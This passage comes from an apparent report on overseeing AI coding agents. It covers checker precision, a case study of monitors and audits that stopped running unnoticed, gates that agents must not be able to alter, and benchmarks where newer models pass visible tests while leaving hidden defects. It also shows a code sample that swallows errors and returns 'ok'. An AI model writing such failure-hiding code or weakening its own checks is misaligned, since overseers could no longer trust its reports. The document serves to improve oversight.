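| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 41 reports are real, a precision of 29 percent. The checker wrongly flags just 3 percent of the correct calls, but there are so many correct calls that these false reports outnumber the violations. On a benchmark where half the calls are violations, the same checker would produce 300 true reports and 15 false ones, a precision of 95 percent. Precision on such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a team will get.

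The checker is still useful. A developer who reads only the 41 reported calls, instead of all 1,000, finds more than half of the violations. Violations make up 0.8 percent of the unreported calls, compared with 2 percent of all calls. But a developer who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may dismiss the next report even if it is correct.

A second checker can catch some of the remaining eight violations. How many depends on m, the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses:

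violations missed by both = 8 × m

Suppose the second checker also has a recall of 60 percent overall.

| How the misses are related | m | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 3.2 |
| Partly shared | 70% | 5.6 |
| Identical | 100% | 8 |

The second checker also adds false alarms. If the two checkers' false alarms are independent too, there will be about 58 in all, and the team will have to examine about 75 reports to find 17 violations. Acting only when both checkers agree would leave about seven true reports and one false one, but would miss 13 of the 20 violations.

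Two reviewers from the same model family probably share many misses. Different models would share fewer, but in the voting experiment described earlier, combining twelve models achieved less than half the gain that full independence would have brought. Combining different methods is more promising. A model's misreading of the documentation doesn't affect a sanitizer that runs the code, and a model that reads the documentation may flag a condition that no test triggers. But checkers that work from written rules will all miss violations of a rule nobody has written down, so m is 100 percent for those violations no matter how many such checkers a team installs.

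### Checks that stopped running

The calculation assumes that the checker runs. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a system in which this was not always true. Coding agents had written the software for an operator with no formal training in software engineering, and a healthcare practice used it for notes, scheduling and payroll. The researchers interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records.

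One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation. The operator then tried each change in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. Other agents audited the whole project from time to time. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers. The agents had no access to production data.

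This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. The clearest failures involved things she could judge only from a report:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result, so checks that didn't run dropped out of the total.
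- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

The pass-rate fault is easy to reproduce. Suppose a project has 100 checks, of which 72 pass, 3 fail and 25 never run. Dividing 72 by the 75 checks that ran gives a pass rate of 96 percent, while dividing by the 100 that should have run gives 72 percent. If the three failing checks also stop running, the first figure rises to 100 percent.

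These are silent failures in the software that was supposed to detect failures. A monitor also has a contract, which is to run on schedule and measure the right thing. Overseers rely on both conditions, and nothing in this project enforced either.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told the researchers. She had the agents deliberately recreate a known failure and confirmed that the corresponding check failed. The researchers also compared her checks with four outside lists of security requirements that hadn't been used to create them, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

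The case shows that such failures happen, but not how often. It covers one operator and one system, and doesn't establish that the checks reduced the number of defects or made the platform secure. Ferris and Bonilla note that the reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots.

### What an overseer can require

An overseer can ask an agent to list its assumptions about every call to outside code. Such a list might look like this:

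| Call | Assumption | Where it comes from | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy(buf, buf + 1024, n)` | n is at most 1,024 | C standard | An `if` on the previous line |
| `largest_prime_factor(n)` | n is not a prime | Function's documentation | Nothing |
| `search(department="it")` | "it" includes engineers | Guess | Nothing |

The last two columns are the useful ones because they show a reviewer which calls depend on a guess or an unchecked condition. After release, the team can also use the list to look up every assumption about a library when a new version comes out, instead of rereading the code.

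There seems to be no direct evidence that these lists reduce violations. The closest evidence comes from Foresight-SWE, where a proactive prompt improved two models' results and worsened a third's. The 91.2 percent repair rate suggests that agents can fix most problems once somebody has described them, but an agent will leave any assumption it hasn't noticed off its list. An overseer can partly compensate by having a different model compile a list from the documentation, without seeing the code, and then comparing the two lists.

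People should approve the rules that the checks enforce, since an agent may have misread the documentation when writing them. Showing people examples instead of formulas should help, but the experiments on this were small and mostly concerned code and postconditions, so they are at best suggestive for API rules. There is stronger evidence for running a program that breaks the rule, as GPTAid does, but this works only if the violation causes a visible error.

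The evidence is strongest for requiring code to pass a check before it is accepted. Requiring every version of one agent's GPU kernels to pass the verifier KernelArmor increased the number of final kernels that were provably safe from a few to all of them. Such a check covers only the conditions in its contract, and the agent must not be able to change the contract or turn off the check.

The gate's own failures also have to be visible. The case study suggests some low-effort precautions: keeping a list of the checks that should run, counting a missing result as a failure, and regularly planting a known violation to see whether the check reports it. A monitor that can make automatic repairs also needs a limit on how often it may try. These precautions follow directly from the incidents, but nobody has measured how much they help.

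Agents may also write code that hides its own failures, as in this simplified example:

```
try:
    save(record)
except Exception:
    log("save failed")
return "ok"
```

The caller gets "ok" whether or not the program saved the record. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran a scanner for such patterns on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It found 0.435 serious cases per AI file and 0.242 per human file. This is weak evidence, because the findings are matches by Parris's own scanner, not confirmed defects, and some programs have good reason to continue after an error. But the pattern is easy to search for, and an overseer can forbid it in any code that performs a check.

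Some violations will get through, so a team also needs to monitor the software after release. A rare fault that 500 tests would probably miss can occur a hundred times a day in a busy service. Counting crashes won't reveal silent violations, but the team can check conditions while the program runs, or send a sample of requests to both the old and new versions and compare the answers. Runtime checks caught most of the silent training errors in the TrainCheck study, but most reports from the Java monitors were false alarms. Comparing versions can't reveal a fault that both share.

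### Cheaper checks or too much code

Some people expect better models and cheap verification to shrink this problem, and others expect the volume of code to outrun any review. Both views are compatible with the evidence so far, because the number of hidden violations depends on three quantities:

hidden violations = calls written × violation rate × share missed by every check

The growth in pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study suggests that a company could write 3.1 times as many calls. If it does, the product of the other two factors has to fall by 68 percent to keep the number constant.

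Drops of that size have occurred when somebody wrote the condition in a form a machine could check. Listing the permitted values of one service's `department` parameter eliminated the models' silent failures on that parameter, and KernelArmor had a similarly large effect. Checking is also getting cheap. KernelArmor costs a few dollars per implementation, and an Opus 5.5 review cost about nine cents on average in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

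The results are less encouraging for conditions that nobody has written down, and a stronger model can do worse in one respect. The table below shows results for three open models from Foresight-SWE. The last column, which is the difference between the other two, gives the share of tasks in which the model passed the original tests but left the later defect in the code.

| Model | Task completed | Completed and defect avoided | Completed with the defect |
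|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.7% | 7.1% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5% | 18.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 71.2% |

Qwen3.8 completed more tasks without the defect than the older Qwen3.5, but it also produced almost five times as many solutions that looked finished despite having the defect. It was no better at avoiding the defects, passing an average of 22.9 percent of the tests for them, compared with 26.4 percent for Qwen3.5. The older model usually failed the original tests, so a developer would have known not to merge its work. The benchmark contains only tasks where a natural solution has a hidden defect, so hidden failures would be much less common in ordinary work, but the same shift from visible to hidden failure could occur there.

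Prompting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Self-review cut the share of Claude Opus 5's completed tasks that had the defect from 53 to 33 percent, a relative fall of 39 percent, and some of that fall came from changes that broke the original task. A fall of that size would not offset a threefold increase in volume. Models may improve enough to close the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13 points from a few sentences of instruction, which suggests that it had some ability to foresee these problems that it didn't apply without prompting. Until models close the gap, a team that triples its output should expect more silent violations of unstated API contracts, even if its reverts and test results look the same.
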